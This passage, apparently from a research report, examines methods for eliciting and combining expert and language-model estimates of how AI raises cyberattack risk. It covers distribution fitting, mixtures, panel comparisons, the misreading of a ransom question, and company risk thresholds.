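Proportional stretching is simple but crude. An expert with a best guess of 10%, a lowest value of 2% and only 50% confidence would get a new lowest value of about −4%, which the organisers would have to raise to zero. The method may also widen ranges too little. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of the best guess, going from 70% to 90% confidence would mean multiplying the distance to each end of the range by about 1.59, and the range would be 24% to 72%. Rescaled ranges are fine for comparing experts on a chart, but organisers should keep the original answers, because the expert never gave the new ones.

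### From three numbers to a curve

SaferAI instead fits a probability distribution to each answer, which is a curve showing how likely the expert considers every possible value. Murray and colleagues use beta distributions for probabilities, because these stay between 0 and 1 and can lean in either direction. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a PERT distribution, a related curve with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is:

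*mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6*

If an attacker makes at least 2 attempts a year, most likely 5 and at most 14, the mean is (2 + 4 × 5 + 14) / 6 = 6. This is higher than the best guess of 5 because the range extends further above it than below.

Murray and colleagues treat an expert's best guess as the most likely value, citing research that experts tend to report this rather than an average. The difference matters when several factors are multiplied. Multiplying four best guesses of 5 gives 625, while multiplying four means of 6 gives 1,296. If the factors vary independently, multiplying the best guesses therefore gives less than half the expected product.

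An expert who is 70% confident in a range of 2 to 14 thinks there is a 30% chance that the true value lies outside it. SaferAI's fitting program therefore sets *a* and *b*, the ends of the distribution, so that 30% of the probability falls outside the range, instead of setting them to the expert's own lowest and highest plausible values. As a result, the mean will probably be somewhat higher than 6.

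A beta distribution usually can't match an expert's estimate exactly, because it has only two adjustable settings and the estimate imposes three conditions: the best guess and the two ends of the range. Suppose the best guess is 40% and the expert sees a 5% chance that the truth is below 27% and a 5% chance that it is above 66%. A beta curve that peaks at 40% and matches the upper end has its lower end at about 19%. One that peaks at 40% and matches the lower end has its upper end at about 55%. The fitted curve is therefore a compromise, so organisers should show it to experts and ask whether it reflects their views.

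Neither curve works well for rare disasters. Murray and colleagues expect that a few extremely costly attacks account for much of the average damage, and experts find it hard to allow for these when they estimate an average. The team thinks its method probably underestimates the risk in such cases and suggests modelling extreme losses separately. Decision-makers might also prefer to know the chance that annual damage exceeds some amount, which an average doesn't show.

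### Drawing from one expert at a time

To combine the curves, SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing random values many times and examining the spread of the results. Each run has three steps:

1. The program picks one expert at random, with the same chance for each.
2. It draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves.
3. It puts these values into the harm formula to get a figure for annual damage.

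In each run, the second step uses the same expert's answers for every factor. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attacks and their chance of success, which would quadruple the number of successful attacks, and another thinks it will change neither. Using one expert per run gives a multiplier of 4 in half the runs and 1 in the other half. If the program chose an expert separately for each factor, half the runs would give a multiplier of 2, which neither expert expects.

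Mixing experts' estimates can also create a disagreement that the experts don't have. If one expects twice as many attacks with the same chance of success, and the other expects the same number of attacks with twice the chance of success, both expect successful attacks to double. Drawing the number of attacks and the chance of success separately, each from either expert, would produce multipliers of 1, 2 and 4.

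The combined distribution, called a mixture, preserves disagreement because each expert's view remains a separate part of it. On the hardest task in SaferAI's pilot, two experts answered 38% and three answered 70% or 75%. A mixture of their views could have two peaks, whereas the average is 58%, which none of them answered.

The method still treats the factors in one expert's answers as unrelated. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, but their model leaves out this link. An expert who is unsure how capable AI will be may think the factors will either all be high or all be low. Drawing each factor separately makes both outcomes look rarer than the expert believes they are.

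### One panel, two headlines

The organisers also have to decide which summary statistic to report. If three experts think AI will multiply a risk by 1.2, 1.5 and 10, the mean is 4.2 and the median is 1.5. An organiser could truthfully report either that the panel expects AI to quadruple the risk or that it expects AI to raise the risk by half.

Someone who wants to know the expected damage, and thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, needs the mean. But one expert's answer can change the mean a lot. If the third expert had said 100 because of a misunderstanding, the mean would be 34, while the median would still be 1.5. Using the median protects against such mistakes, but it also means ignoring an expert who has a good reason to be worried.

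With small panels, the median can also shift a lot if one expert drops out. On the pilot's hardest task, the median was 70%, 12 percentage points above the mean. If one of the two experts who answered 70% had left early, the median would have fallen to 54%.

SaferAI shows experts the median after the first round, so that outliers don't dominate the discussion, and reports means at the end. In the human panel's results for ransomware against small companies, Murray and colleagues found that more than three quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the reported mean. Organisers can print every estimate instead of choosing a summary when there are only three experts, and can show the whole distribution next to the mean when the panel is larger.

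### What the nine models produced

Murray and colleagues ran the simulation for all nine of their scenarios with the best AI of late 2025, and again with a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. The uplift estimates came largely from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the team prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts.

| Measure | Result with the AI of late 2025 |
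|---|---|
| Expected annual damage | Higher than the baseline in seven of nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | Higher in all scenarios except data breach and espionage |
| Number of attacks | Largest increases in phishing and data breach, with a decrease in espionage |

The estimated risk was considerably higher again with the hypothetical AI. More capable attackers did not consistently gain more or less than weaker ones.

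The team used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its causes, to find out which factors drove the changes. Because the factors are multiplied together, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its change. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their chance of success, the total rises eightfold. The method attributes a third of that increase to the number of attackers and two thirds to the chance of success, since log 2 is a third of log 8.

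No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts gave reasons such as a greater risk of attracting police attention and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks. These are plausible, but they came from a language model, not from people who study criminals.

The decreases for espionage and for ransomware against large companies are especially suspect, because the team attributes them partly to the shape of the ranges. The language model often gave a narrower and more symmetrical range than the baseline. Suppose the baseline for a factor is 2, 5 and 14, as in the earlier example, and the model's estimate with AI is 4, 5 and 6. The best guess is still 5, but the mean falls from 6 to 5. If this happened with all four factors in the formula, the estimated damage would fall by about half even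 though no best guess had changed, and all four main factors did fall in the espionage scenario.

Organisers could detect this by reporting the change in the best guess next to the change in the mean. They could also ask anyone who narrows a range to explain why AI should make that factor more certain.

Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative, not as forecasts. They warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers because the field is young and language-model estimators are still experimental. They think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to address first. That seems reasonable for large differences, but the problem with narrow ranges affects comparisons too. It lowers the estimated uplift most in scenarios with very lopsided baselines, so one scenario could rank below another for reasons unrelated to AI.

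### The ransom question

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models repeat SaferAI's study of ransomware against small companies. They ran one panel with GPT-5.1 and another with Claude Opus 4.1, each made up of five copies of the model instructed to answer as different specialists. Fritz is also an author of SaferAI's report, so this was not a fully independent check.

The panels' answers about the size of the ransom were far below the human experts'. According to the briefing sheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay hand over $550,000 on average. But the question was about the average ransom across all successful attacks. A panellist could start from $550,000, or count victims who refuse as paying nothing and start from 30% of that, $165,000.

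In each panel, four of the five language-model panellists started from $165,000. The human experts answered with the amount that paying victims hand over. Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question to ask explicitly for that amount and reran the panels. The table gives the median first-round answers for an AI model that could solve only the easiest benchmark task and for one that could solve the hardest.

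| Panel | Easiest task | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, original wording | $550,000 | $750,000 |
| GPT-5.1, original wording | $180,000 | $220,000 |
| GPT-5.1, restated question | $575,000 | $700,000 |
| Opus 4.1, original wording | $175,000 | $575,000 |
| Opus 4.1, restated question | $575,000 | $1,000,000 |

Restating the question removed most of the gap, except for Opus 4.1 on the hardest task. Its original answer there had been fairly close to the human one, but only by coincidence, because most of its panellists had started from a much lower figure and then assumed a very large increase. The clearer question exposed a real disagreement about how much AI would help. Someone who saw only the final numbers might have concluded that the original wording worked better.

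The cause was easier to find for GPT-5.1, because one of its panellists wrote out the calculation in its rationale. The Opus 4.1 panellists gave only reasons like "slightly better data identification" in their rationales, and Lorenz and Fritz found the $165,000 figure in the models' reasoning traces, the working text that a model produces before its answer.

The second round made the Opus 4.1 panel's results worse. One panellist had started from $550,000 and answered $575,000. After the summary of the first round described one expert as notably higher than the rest, this panellist cut its estimate to $275,000 on the grounds that it was an outlier. The panel came closer to agreement by abandoning the interpretation that the human experts had used. The equivalent GPT-5.1 panellist kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

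The choice between $165,000 and $550,000 depends on whether the formula already multiplies the ransom by the 30% payment rate. If it does, an answer of $165,000 applies that rate twice and gives $49,500 per successful attack. If it doesn't, an answer of $550,000 overstates the average ransom more than threefold. The original wording arguably fits $165,000 better.

A similar confusion may have affected SaferAI's own results. In the scenario of ransomware against large companies, its language-model estimators also lowered their estimate of the ransom. Murray and colleagues may be right that AI tools hindered the attackers, but if the briefing had the same ambiguity, its wording could have caused some of the drop. The reasoning traces would be worth checking for this.

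### What human panels can learn from it

Human experts misread questions too, as two did in SaferAI's pilot. They leave no reasoning traces, so their written rationales may be the only evidence of how they understood a question.

The rationales from the December study would often have been too thin to show whether an expert had started from the wrong figure or simply followed the group. Lorenz and Fritz report that the rationales averaged 234 characters and that the experts left 13% of them blank. They used a language model to classify the rest. By its classification, about 15% mentioned the supplied baseline and fewer than 1% mentioned the panel's average, even though the experts' answers moved closer together in the second round.

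Instead of asking for a general explanation, organisers could ask experts to state briefly what figure they started from, what that figure is an average of, and what made them raise or lower it. They could also give everyone a test case before the first round, such as asking what figure to enter if ten attacks succeed and three victims pay $550,000 each. If an expert enters $165,000, the average across all ten attacks, when the organisers want $550,000, the average across the three victims who paid, the misunderstanding can be corrected before it affects the results.

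Researchers could also use language models to rehearse a study. Repeating SaferAI's study cost Lorenz and Fritz about $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1, and took about 11 minutes with each. At that price and speed, researchers could try several wordings before asking experts for weeks of work. A rehearsal can reveal an ambiguous question even if nobody trusts the models' estimates, although it may miss wording that confuses only people.

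When one answer is far from the rest, the facilitator should first ask the expert who gave it what quantity they estimated. That expert may have understood the question when the others did not, and may give way if the group hears only that the answer is an outlier.

### What to publish and what to hold back

Outsiders can use individual estimates to see where experts disagree and to test whether combining the estimates differently changes the result. SaferAI's pilot is fairly open in this respect. Murray and colleagues published the question, the briefing notes for all five tasks, and anonymous first and final estimates, with the experts' reasons for the first ones. Each expert has the same ID number throughout, so readers can follow one person's answers from task to task.

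The pilot's published estimates have no ranges or confidence levels, so readers can't fit curves to the answers or tell whether an expert who answered 38% considered 70% possible.

SaferAI's later report includes a full baseline model for ransomware against small companies, and its methodology paper prints the prompts for the language-model estimators. In the report, Murray and colleagues promised to separately release the experts' rationales, the estimators' code and an interactive tool for exploring the results. Lorenz and Fritz had access to the nine experts' individual estimates and rationales from both rounds, and they print every language-model panellist's first answer to the ransom question. They needed records this detailed to explain the gap between the panels rather than just report it.

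Anonymity is harder to protect on a small panel. The pilot's paper names nine participants, and someone who knows them might recognise one from a remark about a programming language or a past case. Giving each expert a new number for every question would reduce this risk, but readers could then not draw all factors from one expert at a time. It is probably better to let each expert keep the same number throughout and edit identifying remarks out of the rationales.

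Some rationales also have to stay private, because they explain which weakness would get an attacker past a particular defence or because they draw on a confidential investigation. The estimate, range and confidence rarely help an attacker, so organisers can usually publish them with a general reason, such as "existing tools already do this" or "defenders would probably notice". They can give the full text to a few vetted reviewers who had no part in the study, and mark each removal in the published version so that readers can tell a withheld reason from one the expert never wrote.

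## Comparing judgements between panels and between evaluations

Two panels can give different numbers for the same attack because AI has changed, because their members differ, or because they answered different questions. To detect a change in AI, an evaluator has to know how large the other two effects are.

### Two groups, one question

SaferAI's pilot provides a small check on how much estimates depend on who is on the panel. Two discussion groups answered the same questions about a criminal group's chance of creating malware with help from increasingly capable AI models. Lorenz and Fritz found that the two groups' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, with one group systematically lower.

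On the third of the five tasks, the groups' estimates averaged about 30% and 39%. On the hardest, they averaged 38% and 72%. Both groups started from a 25% baseline, so one thought the strongest AI would raise the criminals' chance of success by about half, and the other thought it would nearly triple it. The lower group's 38% for the strongest AI was also about the same as the higher group's 39% for a much weaker one. If an evaluator had asked the higher group about the weaker AI one year and the lower group about the stronger AI the next, the risk would have seemed unchanged.

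This is a good warning, but the groups were too small to measure how reliable expert panels are. Five people answered the hardest question, three in one group and two in the other. There are ten ways to divide five people like that, so the two lowest answers would make up the smaller group one time in ten by chance. A split of five people can't be very convincing, however far apart the groups' answers are. The other four tasks don't help much, because the same people answered them.

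Members of each group also talked to each other between answers, so the gap could reflect either what the experts believed when they arrived or a single persuasive remark that only one group heard.

Two groups provide even less information about what a third group's average would have been. If group averages follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for their true standard deviation runs from less than half the observed value to about thirty times it. With ten groups, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value, but ten groups of five would require fifty experts, and SaferAI had trouble finding nine.

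### Panels of language models

Language models are an obvious way to get more panels. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants considered human specialists the most valid source of estimates, but scarce. They discussed professional forecasters as a partial substitute and language models as a replacement or supplement, and recommended having the models follow a structured process like that of human panels.

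In Lorenz and Fritz's version, one language model plays every part:

1. The organiser writes several personas. The cyber panel had a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
2. The model answers the question once as each persona, without access to the other answers. Each answer includes a number and a written reason, and the prompts can also ask for a range.
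3. Another copy of the model acts as mediator. It summarises the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement, without identifying who gave which answer.
4. The model answers again as each persona after receiving the summary, and either revises the first estimate or keeps it.
5. The organiser combines the final estimates, usually as a mean or a median.

SaferAI's panel was simpler. Five simulated experts, run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave their estimates in a single round, with no feedback or revision. Murray and colleagues had tried a second round and found it made little difference to the quality of the estimates. They prompted the model to break each benchmark task into steps and judge how hard the steps were before estimating how much an attacker would gain.

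### SaferAI's comparison with its human experts

Murray and colleagues could compare this panel with humans on one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were often lower, by up to 70%. The increase in total risk implied by the model's estimates was sometimes less than a tenth of that implied by the human experts' estimates.

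(The report doesn't specify whether the 6% is relative. If the humans said 50%, "within 6%" could mean 47% to 53% or 44% to 56%. The agreement is close either way.)

Fairly modest differences can produce a tenfold gap because the formula multiplies the factors. If a panel's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each 54% too low, their product is about ten times too low. Good agreement on most questions therefore doesn't rule out a large gap in the result if the answers to the remaining questions are multiplied together.

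The language model also sometimes gave a smaller uplift for a more capable AI, contradicting the instruction that an AI able to solve a harder task can solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that its estimates may have reflected how relevant each task seemed, or may have tracked the tasks' difficulty better than SaferAI's ranking did. The simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the humans did. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the humans allowed for more extreme outcomes, while the language model's uncertainty followed no clear pattern.

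Murray and colleagues conclude that the language model's estimates of total risk may be too low. Their concern is reasonable, since they had no human panel for the other eight scenarios. But nobody knows which panel is closer to the truth, and nine people's guesses about the number of future ransomware groups are not a very reliable standard.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Lorenz and Fritz had a panel make predictions that could be checked. They took published results showing how often various AI agents solved the tasks in three cyber benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and asked the panel to predict it from the other results and from descriptions of the agents and the benchmark.

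| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores: GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1 | Average error in percentage points: GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1 | Error from guessing the average of the other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

The models don't seem to have produced these results from memory. When Lorenz and Fritz asked them to recall the Cybench scores without giving them any of the other results, the average errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points. For agents whose results came out after the models' training data ended, the errors were only slightly larger than before.

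The BountyBench correlation somewhat overstates how good the panels' judgements were. That benchmark has three kinds of task, and agents are far better at fixing flaws than at detecting them, so anyone who knows this can get a high correlation. A rule that ignores the agent and uses the average for each kind of task reaches 0.79. Within a single kind of task, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

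The ranges were less impressive than the best guesses. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz caution against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals. An evaluator who treated them as 90% ranges would expect the true value to fall outside them 10% of the time, but it did so 20% to 61% of the time.

### Five personas are not five experts

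Lorenz and Fritz also used SaferAI's ransomware questions to measure where the variation in a language-model panel comes from. In the first round, answers from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while answers from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models fell only to 4.4.

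The choice of model mattered more than the choice of personas. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's pilot with five identical superforecasters instead of the five specialists, the results moved by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. A panel of five personas on one model is therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts, and its near-unanimous final round could easily give a false impression of certainty.

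Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and by the disagreement between models. An organiser with the budget for five personas can probably run them on several models too, which would add more variety than writing more elaborate biographies.

### From benchmarks to criminals

Predicting an AI agent's benchmark score is different from predicting what a criminal would do with the agent. To test what the panels were relying on, Lorenz and Fritz withheld the agents' names and the benchmark descriptions, and the correlation on Cybench and CyberGym was negative. Adding a description of the benchmark barely helped, and most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names. The panels evidently knew that some AI models are better than others. This is useful, but it is different from knowing how ransomware groups recruit or how quickly a hospital notices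 an intruder.

The panels could also work from the scores of similar agents. If a panel knows that one agent scored 38% and a weaker one scored 22.5%, it can place a third between them. There is no comparable list of success rates for attackers. The largest errors on CyberGym came where the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had been shown. A panel that estimates the effect of unprecedented AI has the same problem, and nobody can check its estimate against a real score afterwards.

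The benchmark test also used a single round of estimates, so it doesn't show whether the mediator's summary improves answers. On the ambiguous ransom question, the summary made one panel's answers worse.

Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on benchmarks and sensitivity to evidence as necessary conditions, so failing either rules out a panel, but passing both does not prove it right. Murray and colleagues' checks have the same limitation. For example, they tested whether their language model could predict from a puzzle's description how long the fastest human team had taken, and whether its estimates moved sensibly when they changed the attacker's skill or the target's defences. An estimator could pass the second test even if its estimates for every attacker were wrong by a factor of ten.

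### What agreement with humans is worth

Agreement with human experts is the other main evidence for language-model panels. On the pilot's questions, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average within 5.0 points of the higher human group's, closer than the two human groups were to each other. GPT-5.1 must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from the lower group, and matching one of two groups that disagree is a fairly easy test. Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from the higher group.

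The experts and the models may also agree because they share sources. Both started from the same briefing and baseline, and the models had probably learned from the reports and articles that the experts read, so they may have the same blind spots. Lorenz and Fritz found the closest agreement near the supplied baselines, where a panel that stayed close to the baseline would also do well. They compared the benchmark predictions with simple rules, and a similar comparison would be worthwhile here, for instance with a rule that adds five points to the baseline for each harder task.

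Panels can give the same reasons and still reach different conclusions. The table shows the median final estimates for the most capable AI in SaferAI's ransomware scenario. The last row is the product of the medians, which is only a rough estimate of the number of attacks each panel expected.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
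| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Both language-model panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as police attention and a crowded criminal market. Yet GPT-5.1's answers imply about four times as many attempts as before, and Opus 4.1's imply nearly eighty times as many. The panels disagreed about how much these limits would restrict growth, and a reader could not have detected that disagreement from the rationales.

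Opus 4.1's estimates were also far above the humans' here, whereas SaferAI found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same developer, gave lower estimates of quantities than humans did. Some of the contrast may come from the choice of statistic, because SaferAI compared mean total risk, which a few very high human answers can pull up, while Lorenz and Fritz mostly compared medians. Still, the contrast means that "language models are more cautious than experts" isn't a safe rule for correcting an estimate.

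Seed questions about unpublished trials would be a better test, because humans and language models couldn't agree on them just by having seen the same published answer.

### Five organisations, five different questions

Organisations also rarely estimate the same thing, which makes their judgements hard to compare. The table shows what each one specifies.

The OpenAI rows use the wording of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*), but the definition of the Critical level in a November article by The Insider, *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, still matches part of the 2025 text. The Anthropic row uses version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The Frontier Model Forum printed the same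 wording in February 2026, but it is worth checking against the version in force before relying on it.

| Organisation | Attacker | Target | AI assistance | Baseline | Steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, cost survey | Median-skilled Google security expert | Victims of 13 past attacks | None assumed; the survey shows where AI could save most | Cost of repeating the attack without AI | Seven kill-chain phases | Days of work and dollars per phase |
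| SaferAI | One level from OC1 to OC5 per scenario | Target type, sometimes split by size | Full access to AI that can solve tasks up to a set difficulty | AI gives no meaningful help | ATT&CK tactics | Expected annual damage |
| GovAI, worms | OC1 to OC5, with the threshold set at OC2 | More than 10 million vulnerable systems | AI that lets 25% of OC2 actors develop an elite exploit in three months | Risk before AI reaches that level | Two stages | Expected annual damage from the first attack |
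| OpenAI, High | Not specified | "Reasonably hardened" targets, for whole operations | Automates whole operations, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities | Existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks | None | Whether the model has the capability |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not specified | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets generally | Develops zero-day exploits without human intervention, or plans and runs novel attacks from a high-level goal | None stated | None | Whether the model has the capability |
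| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Not specified | Not specified | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated destructive attacks | None stated | None | Whether the model has the capability |

Differences in the assumed attacker are the most serious obstacle to comparison, because no multiplier can convert the number of working days a professional needs for a phase into the probability that a hobbyist ever finishes it. Differences in the form of assistance are nearly as serious, since a model's success rate when it works alone is poor evidence of how much it would help a skilled team.

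The company thresholds can't be compared directly with SaferAI's or GovAI's results, because the thresholds describe a capability but not how many people would use it or how much damage those people would do. If SaferAI estimated that a model doubles the damage from ransomware, nobody could tell from Anthropic's wording whether doubling counts as "significantly" enhancing attacks, or whether ransomware counts as a sophisticated destructive attack.

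### What can be converted

Some of the differences are only differences of unit, and an evaluator can remove them with a little arithmetic.

Frequencies are one example. GovAI calculates the chance of at least one attack in a year, while SaferAI uses the expected number of attacks. If attacks arrive independently at a steady rate, the two are related:

*expected attacks per year = −ln(1 − chance of at least one attack)*

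If attacks occur independently and at a constant average rate, a 28% chance of at least one attack in a year corresponds to an average of about 0.33 attacks a year, and a 90% chance to about 2.3. Independence is doubtful for worms, because a first attack could change the odds of a second, so the conversion is safest when attacks are rare.

Damage per event and damage per year can also be converted into each other if someone has estimated the frequency. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An attack that would cost $10 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year is ten times that damage threshold, but it adds only $100 million to expected annual damage. A company that looks at single events and an evaluator who looks at annual averages could therefore disagree about this attack even if they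 agree on all the facts.

A threshold can be compared with a survey when both are expressed in terms of cost. Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, sets a threshold at a tenfold reduction in what it costs an expert attacker to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Based on the average cost shares in Google DeepMind's survey, AI would have to make the five most expensive of an attack's seven phases free to cut its total cost tenfold. The calculation is rough because few of the surveyed attacks were on infrastructure, but it suggests that Magic's threshold is very hard to reach for a whole attack. It is probably much easier to reach for finding zero-days alone.

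Evaluators can combine uplift estimates that use different baselines by multiplying them. If today's AI doubles an attacker's chance of success compared with no AI, and a new model multiplies that higher chance by 1.25, the new model's uplift over no AI is 2 × 1.25, or 2.5 times. This works only if both estimates concern the same attacker and target.

An evaluator can combine SaferAI's probabilities for separate tactics into one probability for a larger stage, but can't split GovAI's "everything else" into tactics. An evaluator also can't convert the cost of a phase into its chance of success without more data.

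### Two readings of the company thresholds

Two analyses compared the thresholds of many companies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, appeared in January 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum's report followed in February.

The Forum presented its two typical triggers, significant help for non-experts and fully automated attacks, as an emerging consensus. It also noted that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major warning sign.

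The published wording only weakly supports the first part of that consensus. The Forum's table covers six companies, and only Amazon and Microsoft mention the attacker's skill. Amazon's threshold concerns a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, and Microsoft's top level covers experts as well as novices. The Berkeley researchers classified the same kind of material and listed one company under low-skilled attackers and three under highly skilled ones. The Forum drew on discussions among its member companies, so it may know about intentions that the companies didn't write down, but outsiders can only hold a company to its written threshold.

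The Berkeley researchers found five recurring weaknesses:

- The thresholds concentrate on novel threats and may miss gradual improvements in common attacks.
- They are yes-or-no cut-offs without probabilities.
- They use vague words such as "meaningful" and "material".
- They don't state a clear baseline.
- They leave unclear whether the company is assessing the model alone or the model in the hands of a particular kind of user.

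The first criticism has held up only in part. The researchers called the automated takeover of a fully patched network a low-probability event. By August, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. A threshold for a remote threat proved useful within months. But the thresholds could still miss a model that only makes ordinary fraud 30% more profitable.

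A company eventually has to make a yes-or-no decision, so a cut-off is hard to avoid, but the definition leaves out how sure the company has to be. OpenAI based its August statement on internal evaluations and expert assessments, and eleven days later OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. Another company with the same definition might wait for proof, and its model would appear less dangerous in the meantime.

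Even a confirmed rating can be hard to check from outside. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. This is strong evidence of skill, but one way to meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical" requires the model to work without human intervention, and the count doesn't show how much people contributed.

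The vagueness seems fixable, since a few companies have used numbers. Magic uses a tenfold cost reduction, and Meta refers to vulnerabilities that would take expert teams a month or more to find. OpenAI's 2023 trial framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks. This was one of the few thresholds that an outside evaluator could have tested by timing the tasks. OpenAI later dropped it, and the Berkeley researchers couldn't establish why.

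The missing baseline may be the most important weakness. The Berkeley researchers worry that companies compare each new model with existing AI, so that growing danger comes to seem normal. For example, if five successive models each raise attackers' success by 20% over the last, every release looks like a modest step, but together they multiply that success by about 2.5. Comparing with existing AI is still useful because it shows what a particular release adds, and a company could report both figures.

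The Forum also raises a question that none of these definitions settles. AI might help one group carry out a single enormous attack, or help thousands of novices carry out small attacks that together overwhelm defenders. A threshold defined for a single attacker can miss the second case.

### Telling a change in AI from a change in panel

Sharing some questions between organisations would reduce most of these problems. They could agree on one scenario, such as an OC2 attacker with three months and full access to the model, targeting a company of 200 people with a stated list of defences. Each organisation could keep its own methods and thresholds but also estimate the attacker's chance of success with and without the model. The results would show whether OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about the danger or only describe it differently.

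To measure change over time, evaluators also need a question that stays the same. The Forum suggests comparing new models with a reference model to see whether their general capability has materially changed. Expert panels can also use a reference model. In a hypothetical example, a panel in 2026 estimates the chance of success with a reference model, and a different panel in 2027 estimates it for both that model and a new one.

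| AI model | 2026 panel | 2027 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 35% | 45% |
| New model | Not asked | 60% |

The second panel gave the unchanged reference model 10 points more than the first panel did. If it was equally generous to the new model, AI accounts for about 15 of the 25 points between the headline results.

The other 10 points could come from the change in panel members or from what everyone learned during the year. To tell which, organisers can invite some of the first panel back. If the returning experts also raise their estimate for the reference model, new evidence is the more likely explanation. If they repeat their old answers, the newcomers are probably just more worried. The written scenario has to describe the same defences in both years, or a change in defences will look like a change in AI.

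Returning experts also make comparisons between small panels more precise. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two separate panels of nine has a standard error of about 9 points, so the 10-point shift in the example could easily be chance. If the same nine people answer both times and their two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to about 4 points. But people may remember their old answers and want to appear consistent, which is a good reason to mix returning members with new ones.

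Language models make comparing judgements easier, because an organiser can keep the same model, personas and prompts and change only the question. If the organiser moves to a newer model, both the old and new models should answer the same questions at least once. Open-weight models are useful here because nobody can withdraw a copy the organiser already has. In Lorenz and Fritz's tests, two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, predicted benchmark scores about as well as the closed models.

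A frozen model has no information about later attacks, so the organiser has to supply the news, and the model's answers may then change too much. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study of how far melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. When they added a few years of recent measurements, which were very close to the earlier trend, GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11% to 28%, including those for 2300. They do not claim that the new figures are better. An organiser who runs the same frozen panel with and without the new briefing can at least measure how much of a change comes from the briefing, and then ask human experts whether the news justified it.

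## Checking threat models against real incidents

Real attacks give evaluators evidence that does not come from a panel. A well-documented incident can test four parts of a threat model:

1. whether attackers with the assumed profile exist
2. whether they take the assumed steps
3. where in the attack they use AI
4. whether AI changes the outcome

A single case can show that a kind of attacker exists. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Investigators can often work out an attacker's steps and tools from the traces left behind. It is much harder to tell whether AI changed the outcome, because nobody has a record of the same attack without AI.

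### Presence and cause

Most statistics on AI-enabled attacks count cases where AI was present. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Victims may not notice that a scammer used AI, or may suspect AI where there was none. Some would have lost the money even if the scammer hadn't used AI.

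Growth figures have the same weakness. Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), a white paper written with companies and international bodies, cites an industry estimate that AI-enabled operations by attackers rose by about 89% in 2025. The estimate would be the same if attackers carried out 1,000 operations in both years but used AI in 100 of them the first year and 189 the second.

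To argue that AI caused an attack to succeed, investigators need evidence that the attacker would otherwise have failed or given up at some step. This could be evidence that the attacker failed at that step before adopting AI, or that similar groups without AI still fail at it.

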